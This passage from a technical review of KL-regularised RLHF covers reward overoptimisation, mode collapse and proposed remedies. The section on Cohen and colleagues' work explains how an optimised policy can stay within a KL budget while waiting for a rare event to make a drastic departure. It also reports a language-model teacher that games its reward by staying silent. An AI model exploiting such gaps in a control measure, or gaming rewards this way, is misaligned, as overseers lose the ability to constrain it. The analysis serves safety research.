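None of the nine methods in the comparison included an explicit KL penalty, so the comparison does not show whether changing the reward works better than restraining the policy. The bonus adds no information about what people prefer. It spreads the risk of errors in the proxy without finding them, and the gold score can still decline once the policy has moved far enough. The researchers could identify each peak in the gold score because a second evaluator scored the policy throughout training. Finding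 that peak with human judges would require new judgements at many points during the run. Gao and colleagues used a synthetic judge to avoid this expense.

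## When the reference policy only imitates the behaviour people trust

A reference policy is usually a model that has learned to predict what people wrote. The designers may trust those people, at least to avoid certain acts, but nobody can write down the probabilities of what they would do, so the penalty uses the model's probabilities instead.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that using an imitation of trusted behaviour as the reference policy makes the penalty unreliable for controlling a capable agent. The penalty is supposed to enforce the rule in the title. The argument depends on the imitator's uncertainty about the people it imitates, so it does not require heavy-tailed reward errors.

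### Close to the imitator, infinitely far from the people

Training a model to predict people makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small. This divergence averages over what the people do, so it is large if the imitator gives a low probability to something they often do, but it hardly changes if the imitator gives a small probability to something they never do. The designers would like to limit KL(policy ‖ people), but the RLHF penalty limits KL(policy ‖ imitator), which averages over what the trained policy does.

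KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that makes two towns at most two kilometres apart if each lies within a kilometre of a third. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a Bernoulli distribution, the distribution of a single yes-or-no choice. If the trusted people never perform an act and an imitator gives it a probability of 1%, the divergence of the people from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A trained policy that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from it. But the policy's divergence from the people includes the term 0.01 × ln(0.01/0), which is infinite. Lowering the 1% towards zero makes the people's divergence from the imitator arbitrarily small, but the policy's divergence from the people stays infinite as long as the probability is above zero.

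The imitator performs the forbidden act only 1% of the time. A policy that always performed it would have a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator, which is within the limits Ziegler and colleagues set for their style tasks.

### From cautious prediction to a bad policy

An imitator learns from a finite number of demonstrations, so in an unfamiliar situation it can't rule out every act that its demonstrators would refuse. To predict the demonstrators well, a Bayesian imitator, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses about them, should therefore assign some probability to such acts.

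Simple acts get more of this leftover probability than complicated ones. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every computable hypothesis and gives each a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of its program in bits. "The teacher says nothing from now on" has a much shorter program than an elaborate sequence of unusual remarks, so it starts with a much larger weight, even if no teacher has ever behaved either way.

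Reinforcement learning can then amplify the leftover probability if the act earns enough reward, as happened to the rare exploit in the business-plan example.

The argument also requires policies with nearly maximal reward to be simple, in the technical sense that a short program can generate their behaviour. The program can be short even if the behaviour looks intricate, because it can search for whatever actions score highest.

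Finally, the argument depends on very high proxy reward being bad, at least often enough to worry about. Cohen and colleagues cite Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who showed in 2020 that when resources are limited, maximising a function of only some of the features people value can be arbitrarily bad for the others. They also cite Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that optimal policies tend to seek power. Both results concern agents pursuing goals in a wider environment. For a chatbot that people judge on single answers, the measurements in which quality falls while proxy reward rises are more direct evidence.

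### Little constraint in new situations

The main theorem considers an agent whose early actions came from trusted people and whose later actions come from an optimiser. Let ξ be the Bayesian imitator, h the history so far, U the function that scores whole histories, and v any target below the highest expected score the agent could reach. E is an event that happens for the first time at the end of h. K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Then some policy π has an expected score above v and satisfies

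KL(π ‖ ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h))] / ln 2.

Once something simple and unprecedented has happened, there is a nearly optimal policy whose total divergence from the imitator, over the entire remaining future, is at most a few program lengths. The constant d covers the code for the search itself and is the same for every event, scoring function and length of time. The last term is included because the search's stopping rule requires the product v · ξ(h). Since v can be any number below the maximum, we can choose one that makes this product simple.

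The proof pairs each hypothesis about the demonstrators with a modified version that predicts the same behaviour until E happens and a search for high-scoring actions from then on. If the modification adds Δ bits to the program, the modified version starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Demonstrations before E can't favour either version, so when E happens the modified hypotheses still hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. The imitator's probability for any future course of action is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the optimising policy's probability for it, and the divergence is at most Δ · ln 2. If Δ is 20 bits, the minimum share is about one in a million and the limit is 13.9 nats. The theorem states a looser limit than the proof gives, because it divides Δ by ln 2 instead of multiplying.

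The limit covers the whole future because the imitator updates its predictions on what the policy has already done. Suppose an imitator assigns a probability of 0.001 to the hypothesis that a teacher will stay silent permanently, and otherwise predicts silence on 1% of turns, independently each time. A policy that always stays silent incurs a divergence of 4.5 nats on the first turn, 2.3 on the second, 0.09 on the third and 0.001 on the fourth. The divergence falls because each silent turn makes permanent silence more probable, so the imitator soon predicts it. The total never exceeds ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, however long the conversation lasts. If the imitator treated every turn as independent, 100 silent turns would produce a divergence of about 460 nats.

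An agent can also wait for a simple unprecedented event before it departs from the imitator's predictions. Behaving exactly as the imitator predicts adds nothing to its divergence, so it can save all the divergence it is allowed for when the event occurs.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on d, which Cohen and colleagues call small but do not quantify. If the search program took 100 characters of code at 8 bits each, it alone would contribute about 555 nats, far more than a typical budget for one response. The theorem would then have little bearing on a single answer from a chatbot. It matters more for a long-running agent whose budget grows with every step.

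### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

The number of demonstrations does not appear in the limit. More data can tighten the constraint only by including more of the simple events, so that any event happening for the first time takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extraordinarily slowly, more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

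The proof relies on the fact that reaching time step T is always unprecedented, and that some enormous values of T have very short descriptions. An arbitrary 100-digit number takes about 332 bits to specify, but 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few symbols. However long the imitator has been learning, there is always a later step with a short description.

That point may be impractically far off, though, because the result doesn't limit how long it takes to reach. Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. This example shows that new situations are common in practice, but it doesn't establish how fast their complexity grows.

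Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected score, even if the reference policy reproduces the trusted people perfectly. In the business-plan example, a policy allowed to move ten percentage points of probability would take them all from the honest answer and raise the exploit from 0.1% to 10.1%. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability, but an imitator rarely gives any action zero probability.

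### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a language model shows the same weakness by training a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, played the student and also served as the reference policy. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

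The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty with a constant coefficient but could not tune it. Once the policy found a rewarding enough strategy, the penalty no longer kept it close to the reference policy, and a penalty strong enough to do so prevented learning from the start. They therefore gave the policy a total KL budget per episode, which they raised gradually from zero to either 10 or 20 nats during the first half of training. The policy was a single trained layer that took Mixtral's internal activations as input and adjusted its token probabilities.

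The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and empty turns use so few tokens that many fit into one episode. With a limit of 20 nats, the policy used much of its allowed divergence early on. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so each further empty turn added little divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns, which again added divergence only once. A limit of 10 nats was too little for it to change the spacing or reliably secure empty replies, but it used nearly all of that divergence on the same strategy, with moderate success.

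GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first policy named, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% (±4.1) | 29.0% (±5.1) |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% (±3.6) | 4.0% (±2.2) |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% (±4.3) | 14.3% (±4.0) |

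More optimisation made the teacher worse and simpler. The researchers describe the outcome as bad, though not catastrophic.

They also argue that the policy moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour that occurs in about one in 22,000 conversations occur in all of them. They find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If so, the policy is more than 10 nats from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of the reference model. They did not measure the training data, so this is a judgement. Web text may well contain transcripts with missing lines, and Mixtral could be predicting its data accurately when it continues them.

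The numbers also warrant some caution. The researchers ran three experiments with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because its policy had learned to earn much less reward. That is reasonable for studying how a well-optimised policy behaves, but it makes the remaining runs a poor guide to how often training goes wrong. The confidence intervals reflect the number of transcripts compared, so they are too narrow to represent differences between so few training runs. No people judged the transcripts, but a conversation is easy to tell from a string of blank turns, so a better judge would probably reach the same verdict.

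The reward was also unusually easy to exploit, because it increased with the number of replies and also depended on their tone. Ten nats is therefore not dangerous in general, and in Wang and colleagues' runs quality kept improving well beyond it.

The experiment dates from 2024. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) published the work at a conference the following year as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, and still described the systems of the time as too weak to show the theoretical failure precisely. Language models have since become much more capable, but the follow-up work described below develops theory and possible remedies without repeating the teacher experiment.

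### Total budgets and per-token budgets

A per-token average can make a long conversation look as tightly constrained as a short one. Cohen and colleagues tested this by retraining their policies on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget, whereas the teacher should have become more normal if the per-token average determined its behaviour.

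The result arises because the policy switches only once. After it has changed the course of the conversation, the extra tokens add little divergence. The researchers therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

A per-token KL allowance can become very loose for a long-running agent. At 0.02 nats per token, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens may use 2,000 nats in total, and it isn't required to spread them evenly. It could follow the reference policy for most of its run and use most of the allowance on one drastic departure.

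A fixed KL coefficient has a related weakness, because repeated rewards can outweigh the one-time penalty for switching behaviour. At β = 0.1, a switch that adds 14 nats of KL divergence reduces the objective by 1.4. If the new behaviour adds 0.1 to the reward for each reply, it offsets that penalty after 14 replies, and each later reply is a net gain. This may be why the researchers' constant coefficient stopped working once the policy had found a strategy it could repeat.

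### How much of the theory applies to real models

Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, and Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealisation as extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failures are a reason to worry about real systems as they become more careful and open-minded. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 of simplicity bias in large networks.

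The theorem needs more than a general preference for simplicity. The experiment confirms that optimisation can steer a language model into a simple pattern that the model then sustains but, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not confirm that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they maximise reward. The pattern in the experiment was silence, which would be just as simple under a reward that punished it.

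An experiment to test the missing premise would need a high-reward strategy whose text looks complicated but which follows from a short instruction to search for reward. It would measure whether a language model gives that text more probability than other text that looks equally strange. Solomonoff induction does, because its hypotheses include programs that plan. A network trained on text may instead give more probability to repetition and blank lines than to clever exploits. If so, the argument gives more reason to expect drift towards dull, degenerate text than towards skilful misbehaviour.

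The people being imitated may also not all be trustworthy. Pretraining data comes from all kinds of people, so a perfect imitation of it would still include harmful acts. Cohen and colleagues require only that the demonstrators avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear, which is a weaker condition than general trustworthiness. Supervised fine-tuning on chosen contractors' work brings a reference policy closer to meeting that condition, but much of the model's behaviour in situations that work doesn't cover still comes from the wider data.

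### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing what the reference policy does when it is uncertain. They adapt an algorithm from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Like the Bayesian imitator, it maintains many hypotheses about the demonstrators, but it gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, instead of averaging the predictions. When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a demonstrator to choose the action.

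For example, three serious hypotheses might give a dubious act probabilities of 0%, 1% and 3%, and give the only alternative 100%, 99% and 97%. An equally weighted average gives the dubious act a probability of 1.3%. The pessimistic imitator gives it 0%, gives the alternative 97%, and asks for help the remaining 3% of the time.

A parameter α decides which hypotheses count as serious. The imitator ranks them by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If the true description of the demonstrators started with weight w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w it stays in this set forever. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators would. A lower reference probability means a larger penalty, so

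KL(policy ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy ‖ people).

With the pessimistic imitator as the reference policy, the rule becomes "don't do anything I mightn't do". If a policy's divergence from the imitator is within a finite limit, its divergence from the people themselves is within the same limit, so it can't perform an act they would never perform.

This guarantee has a price. If the hypotheses disagree about everything, every action has zero probability, and no policy is close to the reference. The trained policy must then be free to stop and wait for a person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time. The expected sum is at most

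A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of possible actions.

In a toy example, the imitator replaced a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It considered about half a million hypotheses about her habits. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. The general bound on the number of times it would ask for help in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The method can evidently need far less help than the bound allows, but the bound is too loose to give a useful estimate of how much human time a real system would need.

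Nobody knows how to run this imitator at the scale of a language model. It requires weighing an enormous set of hypotheses, and the theorems assume that one of them describes the demonstrators exactly. Choosing α also requires an estimate of w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give no general guidance on how to make one. An ensemble of models could replace the set of serious hypotheses, but where catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. That argument would probably be hard to make, since the models in the reward model ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested shared important errors.

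*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related method that developers can compute. The algorithm picks one of several models at random and draws a response from it. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that response, divided by the average across all the models. After R rejections, it abstains. If three models give a response probabilities of 3%, 0.01% and 0.01%, and s is 2, the algorithm accepts it about 1% of the time. The chance that the algorithm returns an unsafe response is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and developers don't need to know which models those are.

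The method filters outputs and does not supply a reference policy for training. It also relies on overlap between the safe models' outputs, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. If two models express the same answer in different words and each gives the other's wording a tiny probability, the algorithm would mostly abstain. Kalai and colleagues tested it on artificial distributions and image generation.

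Ebtekar and Cohen apply pessimism to the reward instead of the reference policy. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers a large negative reward possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new, and it hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected reward falls too low. They prove that when a sufficiently simple event happens for the first time, a mentor is in control. The agent is again an idealisation that no computer can run exactly, and to learn, it must also follow a mentor at random times, though less and less often.

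A different objection applies to every version of the rule. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter remarked that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another gave the example of curing malaria, where people can recognise success even if none of them would have thought of the intermediate steps. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect the method to allow performance somewhat above human level but not the best possible, and they consider that limit acceptable if it avoids catastrophe.

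### Reference policies that are too sure of themselves

A real imitator can also make the opposite error and be far too confident where it has no data. The clearest evidence comes from outside language models. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots that had to walk, rotate a pen in one hand or open a door. The reference policy, a neural network fitted to expert demonstrations, predicted a bell curve over possible movements for each situation.

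Away from the demonstrations, the width of that curve shrank almost to zero, although the network had no basis for certainty there. The KL divergence between two bell curves contains the term

(difference in means)² / (2 × reference variance).

If the trained policy's average movement differs from the reference policy's by 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The gradient that updates the policy grows in the same way. The penalty therefore pulls the trained policy hardest towards the reference policy in situations where the reference policy's predictions are worst.

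Rudner and colleagues changed only the reference policy's variance and kept its average movements fixed, at a level good enough for 60% of the best possible performance. Between 0.01 and 0.001, smaller variances led to larger penalties and gradients, unstable training and lower rewards. Variances below 0.001 led to numbers outside the range the computer could represent.

Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem. In the door task, reference policies with identical average movements gave very different results depending on how they estimated uncertainty. With ordinary networks and ensembles, whose variance had a minimum of about 0.01, the trained policy succeeded at most 20% of the time and later deteriorated. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, the trained policy succeeded nearly every time. The Gaussian process needed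 only modestly more computation for small datasets, but with 15,000 data points each round of training on a running task took 47 seconds instead of 12.

A language model has no variance of this kind, so these figures don't apply to RLHF. The closest equivalent would be a reference policy that gives an extremely low probability to good answers because its demonstrations happened not to include them.

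Rudner and colleagues want a reference policy to spread its probability widely in unfamiliar situations, but Cohen and colleagues' optimiser exploits exactly that spread. Their settings explain much of the difference. A simulated hand that fumbles a door can try again in the next episode, so exploring does little harm. The pessimistic imitator is meant for an agent whose mistakes may be permanent, so the same uncertainty is a reason to stop and ask for help.

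## Why training narrows the range of answers

The reward function and the reference policy also determine how varied a trained model's answers are. Mode collapse occurs when a policy concentrates on one or a few of many equally good responses. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that collapse can be the correct solution of the objective, although researchers often blame poor exploration or flawed optimisation. Under common settings, the policy that maximises the objective has little variety, so even a perfect optimiser would produce a collapsed policy.

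### Losing bad answers and losing good ones

Some narrowing is the purpose of training. Suppose the reference policy gives a question's two correct answers probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, and gives each of nine wrong answers a probability of 0.10. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0. At β = 0.1, the target policy gives the two correct answers about 90% and 10% of the time, and the wrong ones less than 0.05% of the time in total.

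Training lowers entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability, from 2.33 nats to 0.33. The entire drop comes from removing wrong answers. Among the correct answers alone, the odds are 9 to 1 and the entropy is 0.33 nats both before and after training.

A drop in total entropy is therefore weak evidence of harm. Narrowing is harmful when it reduces the variety of answers that users would accept, and measuring that loss requires a way to recognise those answers. In mathematics, researchers can use an answer key. For fiction or advice, they often count distinct phrases or compare meanings, but varied nonsense can also score well on these measures.

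### Small reward gaps become large probability gaps

When two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the log-odds identity implies that their odds under the target are exp(reward gap/β). GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.01 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1, even though under the Bradley-Terry model it means that labellers prefer the higher-reward response only 50.25% of the time. A gap of 0.1 gives odds of about 10⁴³ to 1. With β = 0.03, which Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, a gap of 0.01 gives odds of only 1.4 to 1.

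The next table shows the trade-off in a made-up example. The reference policy gives ten good answers a probability of 1% each, and the bad answers share the other 90%. The good answers score 1.00, 0.99 and so on down to 0.91, and the bad ones score 0.

| β | Probability of all good answers | Best answer's share of that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 15% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 63% |
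| 0.001 | over 99.9% | 99.995% |

At β = 0.1, the model almost never gives the bad answers and still gives all ten good ones. Lowering β to 0.001 raises the average reward only from 0.96 to 1.00, but leaves the model giving a single answer. That answer may also rank first by chance, since reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained with different random seeds often disagreed about the best summary.

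A suitable β exists here because the good answers score much closer to one another than to the bad ones. When the scores of good and bad answers overlap more, no single β removes the bad answers and keeps the good ones. GX-Chen and colleagues saw this tradeoff in a small simulation with 100 possible outputs. A low β made the policy collapse onto the highest-reward outputs, while a high β kept more of the good outputs but also more of the poor ones.

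Training can narrow the range of answers even if every response keeps some probability, because no user would ever see a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which concerns models that score the steps of a solution, proves that the target gives every response some probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is sound, but it allows probabilities this small, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

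### Equal rewards keep the reference policy's preferences

RLVR usually gives every correct answer the same reward, so the two correct answers in the first example keep their 9-to-1 odds however weak the penalty is.

The rarer answer becomes more common in absolute terms, rising from 1% to 10%, so "collapse" is a strong word for this case. But there is still a 35% chance that ten samples from the target won't include it. Longer responses can differ far more in reference probability. If one correct proof is 20 nats less likely than another, the other is nearly 500 million times as likely, and remains so in the target.

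When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, the value of β determines which response the target favours. In another simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one good response had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log probability of −4.05, while a better but rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log probability of −5.95. By the log-odds identity, the two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the more common response at β = 0.15 and the better one at β = 0.10.

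An entropy bonus with coefficient η, added to the KL penalty, changes the target to one proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η)).

If η equals β, the odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 3 to 1. But the bonus flattens the reference policy's odds between all answers, so it also makes nonsense more likely relative to sensible answers.

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, had to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. Across several values of β and several seeds, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one of the ordinary runs. In most cases that number was 1, which the original model already preferred.

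These runs narrowed the range of answers more than the theory requires. With equal rewards, the target keeps the original odds between 1 and 2, so 2 stays less likely than 1. Any run that settled on 2 must have missed the target, so the training process itself caused some of the narrowing.

### Reversing the divergence

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained policy's responses. The forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses, so it becomes very large if the trained policy almost stops giving an answer that the reference policy often gives. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, so switching to forward KL seems like an obvious way to prevent the narrowing.

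That description comes from a different problem, fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If a single bell curve has to fit data with two humps, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one hump, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. A distribution flexible enough to have two humps can fit the data perfectly under either measure. Moreover, the penalty in RLHF measures distance from the reference policy, while the policy that training aims at also depends on the reward.

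With a forward KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target becomes

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they again keep their reference odds. As β approaches zero, Λ approaches the highest reward and the best response takes nearly all the probability.

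Forward KL concentrates probability much more gently, however. If two responses have equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, forward KL with β = 0.001 gives them 95% and 5%, or odds of about 20 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 under reverse KL. At β = 0.01, the two penalties give nearly the same split, 71% to 29% with forward KL and 73% to 27% with reverse KL. Forward KL can therefore slow collapse when β is very small, but it doesn't make a rare good answer as likely as a common good one.

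### If 60% of people prefer one answer

The examples so far have treated the good answers as equally good, or nearly so. When people disagree about which answer is better, it is less clear how often each should appear. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, propose that the policy should give each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, a model asked to suggest one of the two should suggest tea 60% of the time. They call the failure to represent minority preferences "preference collapse", and argue that standard RLHF can cause it even when the reward model is perfect.

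A 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The table shows how often the target policy suggests tea for each reference policy.

| Tea under the reference policy | Tea at β = 1 | Tea at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

The trained policy reproduces the 60% only if the reference policy is neutral and β is exactly 1. Stopping training early can reduce the distortion, but Xiao and colleagues point out that training still moves the policy toward a biased target. They also show that the bias remains with other penalties from the same general family, which compare π with π_ref.

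Their remedy is a different regulariser, a term R(π) added to the reward. The aim is for the best policy to be π(y) = exp(r(y))/Σ exp(r(y′)), which gives any two responses the odds that labellers gave them. At the maximum of Σ π(y) · [r(y) + R(π(y))], the derivative must be the same for every response:

r + R(π) + π · R′(π) = constant.

Under the desired policy, r equals ln π plus a constant. Substituting this leaves R + π · R′ = −ln π + constant. The left side is the derivative of π · R, so integrating and dividing by π gives

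R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π.

Averaging C₁ + C₂/π over the policy's responses gives a fixed number, so neither constant affects the optimisation. The remaining objective is the average reward plus the policy's entropy, with a coefficient of exactly 1 on the entropy and no reference policy.

The method fails on real text without a reference policy. OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, produced text with a perplexity of 2,344 after training this way, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model's text is, token by token, and a value in the thousands indicates near-random words.

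The failure happens because there are so many possible strings. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If 10²⁰ of them made sense, those strings would have to score about 62 points higher than the rest to get even half the probability.

Xiao and colleagues therefore bring the reference policy back as a filter. Responses whose probability under the reference policy is above a chosen threshold get the entropy term, and the rest get the ordinary KL penalty. They measured how far the trained model's odds between pairs of responses differed from the reward model's. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, this divergence fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 with their method, and on OPT-1.3B with β = 0.1, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. For the same Llama model, however, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and entropy, their measure of diversity, fell from 1.05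 to 0.79.

A model that matches the odds between individual strings also may not match people's opinions. If a recommendation for tea had ten equally good wordings and one for coffee had a single wording, each tea wording would be 1.5 times as likely as the coffee one, so the model would recommend tea 94% of the time.

The opposing view is that a policy should give the best answer it can. This is clearly right for factual questions. If 40% of labellers choose a wrong sum, a policy shouldn't give that sum 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues agree, and want a policy to match the split in labellers' preferences only where no single answer is correct and the response depends on opinion.

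Even on matters of taste, matching the proportions of people's preferences can serve them worse than always giving the most popular answer. Suppose 60% of users want tea, 40% want coffee, and the model can't tell who wants which. Always suggesting tea pleases 60% of users. Suggesting tea 60% of the time and coffee 40% of the time pleases 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. But if users ask twice and need only one suggestion they like, matching pleases 76%, while always suggesting tea still pleases 60%.

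Matching also matters when someone uses the model to estimate what a population thinks. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish would decide differently if preferences split 90% to 10% than if they split 20% to 80%. They cite a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often assign over 99% probability to the dominant opinion. Which policy is better depends on how the model is used, and a standard reward for single responses contains no information about that use.

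### How a common answer becomes more common

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, place the cause elsewhere, in the practice of maximising average reward. They analyse a policy with one adjustable number for each possible outcome, trained by following the exact gradient. The log-odds of two outcomes then change at the rate

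p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. A common outcome contributes more to the average, so it gets a larger update, which makes it more common still.

In the example with correct answers at 0.09 and 0.01, the average reward is 0.1, so both have an advantage of 0.9, but the more common answer's update is nine times as large. If we treat all the wrong answers as a single outcome and follow the equation without a penalty, the odds between the two correct answers grow from 9 to 1 to about 73 to 1 when the policy is 90% correct, and about 240 to 1 when it is 99% correct. This growth comes from the path that training takes and isn't required by the goal, since any other split of the same total probability would give the same average reward.

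An experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows the effect on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained a policy with GRPO and an entropy bonus. It found both destinations early in training but ended up almost always going to the one with more paths. A policy that spread itself evenly over all the successful paths would have gone there only five times as often as to the other.

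The paper's equation doesn't support its broad claim that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or algorithm. Adding a KL penalty gives the objective a single maximum, at which equally rewarded answers keep their reference odds, so a run that converged would return to 9 to 1. The algorithm also matters. The natural gradient, a standard variant that corrects for how strongly each adjustment changes the policy, removes the factor p from the updates, so equal rewards leave the odds unchanged.

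The two accounts fit together reasonably well. GX-Chen and colleagues describe where training would settle, and Sinha and colleagues describe a pressure that can push a finite run past that point. This pressure would explain why the runs on the numbers 1 and 2 lost one answer completely. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, also attributes mode collapse to the learning rule and proposes an alternative rule in which each action receives only a finite amount of reinforcement.

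### Paying more for rare good answers

Each group proposes a remedy that raises the reward for good answers the model seldom gives. Mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, works on each batch of sampled responses:

- Choose a threshold τ above which a response counts as good.
- Among the good responses, pick the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
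- Replace the reward of every good response y with r(z) + β · [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].
- Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

The added term exactly cancels the differences in probability that the reference policy creates among good responses, so they are all equally likely under the new target. For the answers with reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, the rarer one receives a bonus of β · ln 9, which is 0.22 at β = 0.1 and only 0.002 at β = 0.001.

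On the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced models that gave both about equally often, with no loss of correctness. The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts. They tested it on separate prompts, with ten responses to each, and scored the responses with a reward model they had not used in training.

| Policy | Score from the separate reward model | Distinct ideas in ten responses | Difference in meaning |
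|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO (a similar algorithm) | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the distinct ideas. Given these errors, the forward KL version still looks better than the ordinary algorithms. The reverse KL version's gain in distinct ideas could be noise, and its responses were the most alike in meaning. Ordinary training had barely reduced the number of distinct ideas, so there was little collapse to repair in this test.

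Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, needs no reference probabilities. The algorithm samples a group of responses, identifies each one's outcome (such as its final answer), and divides its reward by that outcome's share of the group. A lower limit ε on the share prevents extreme scaled rewards. If 12 of 16 responses reach one correct answer and 4 reach another, and each response has a reward of 1, the scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4. In the idealised model, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward, so two correct answers with equal original rewards get 50% each.

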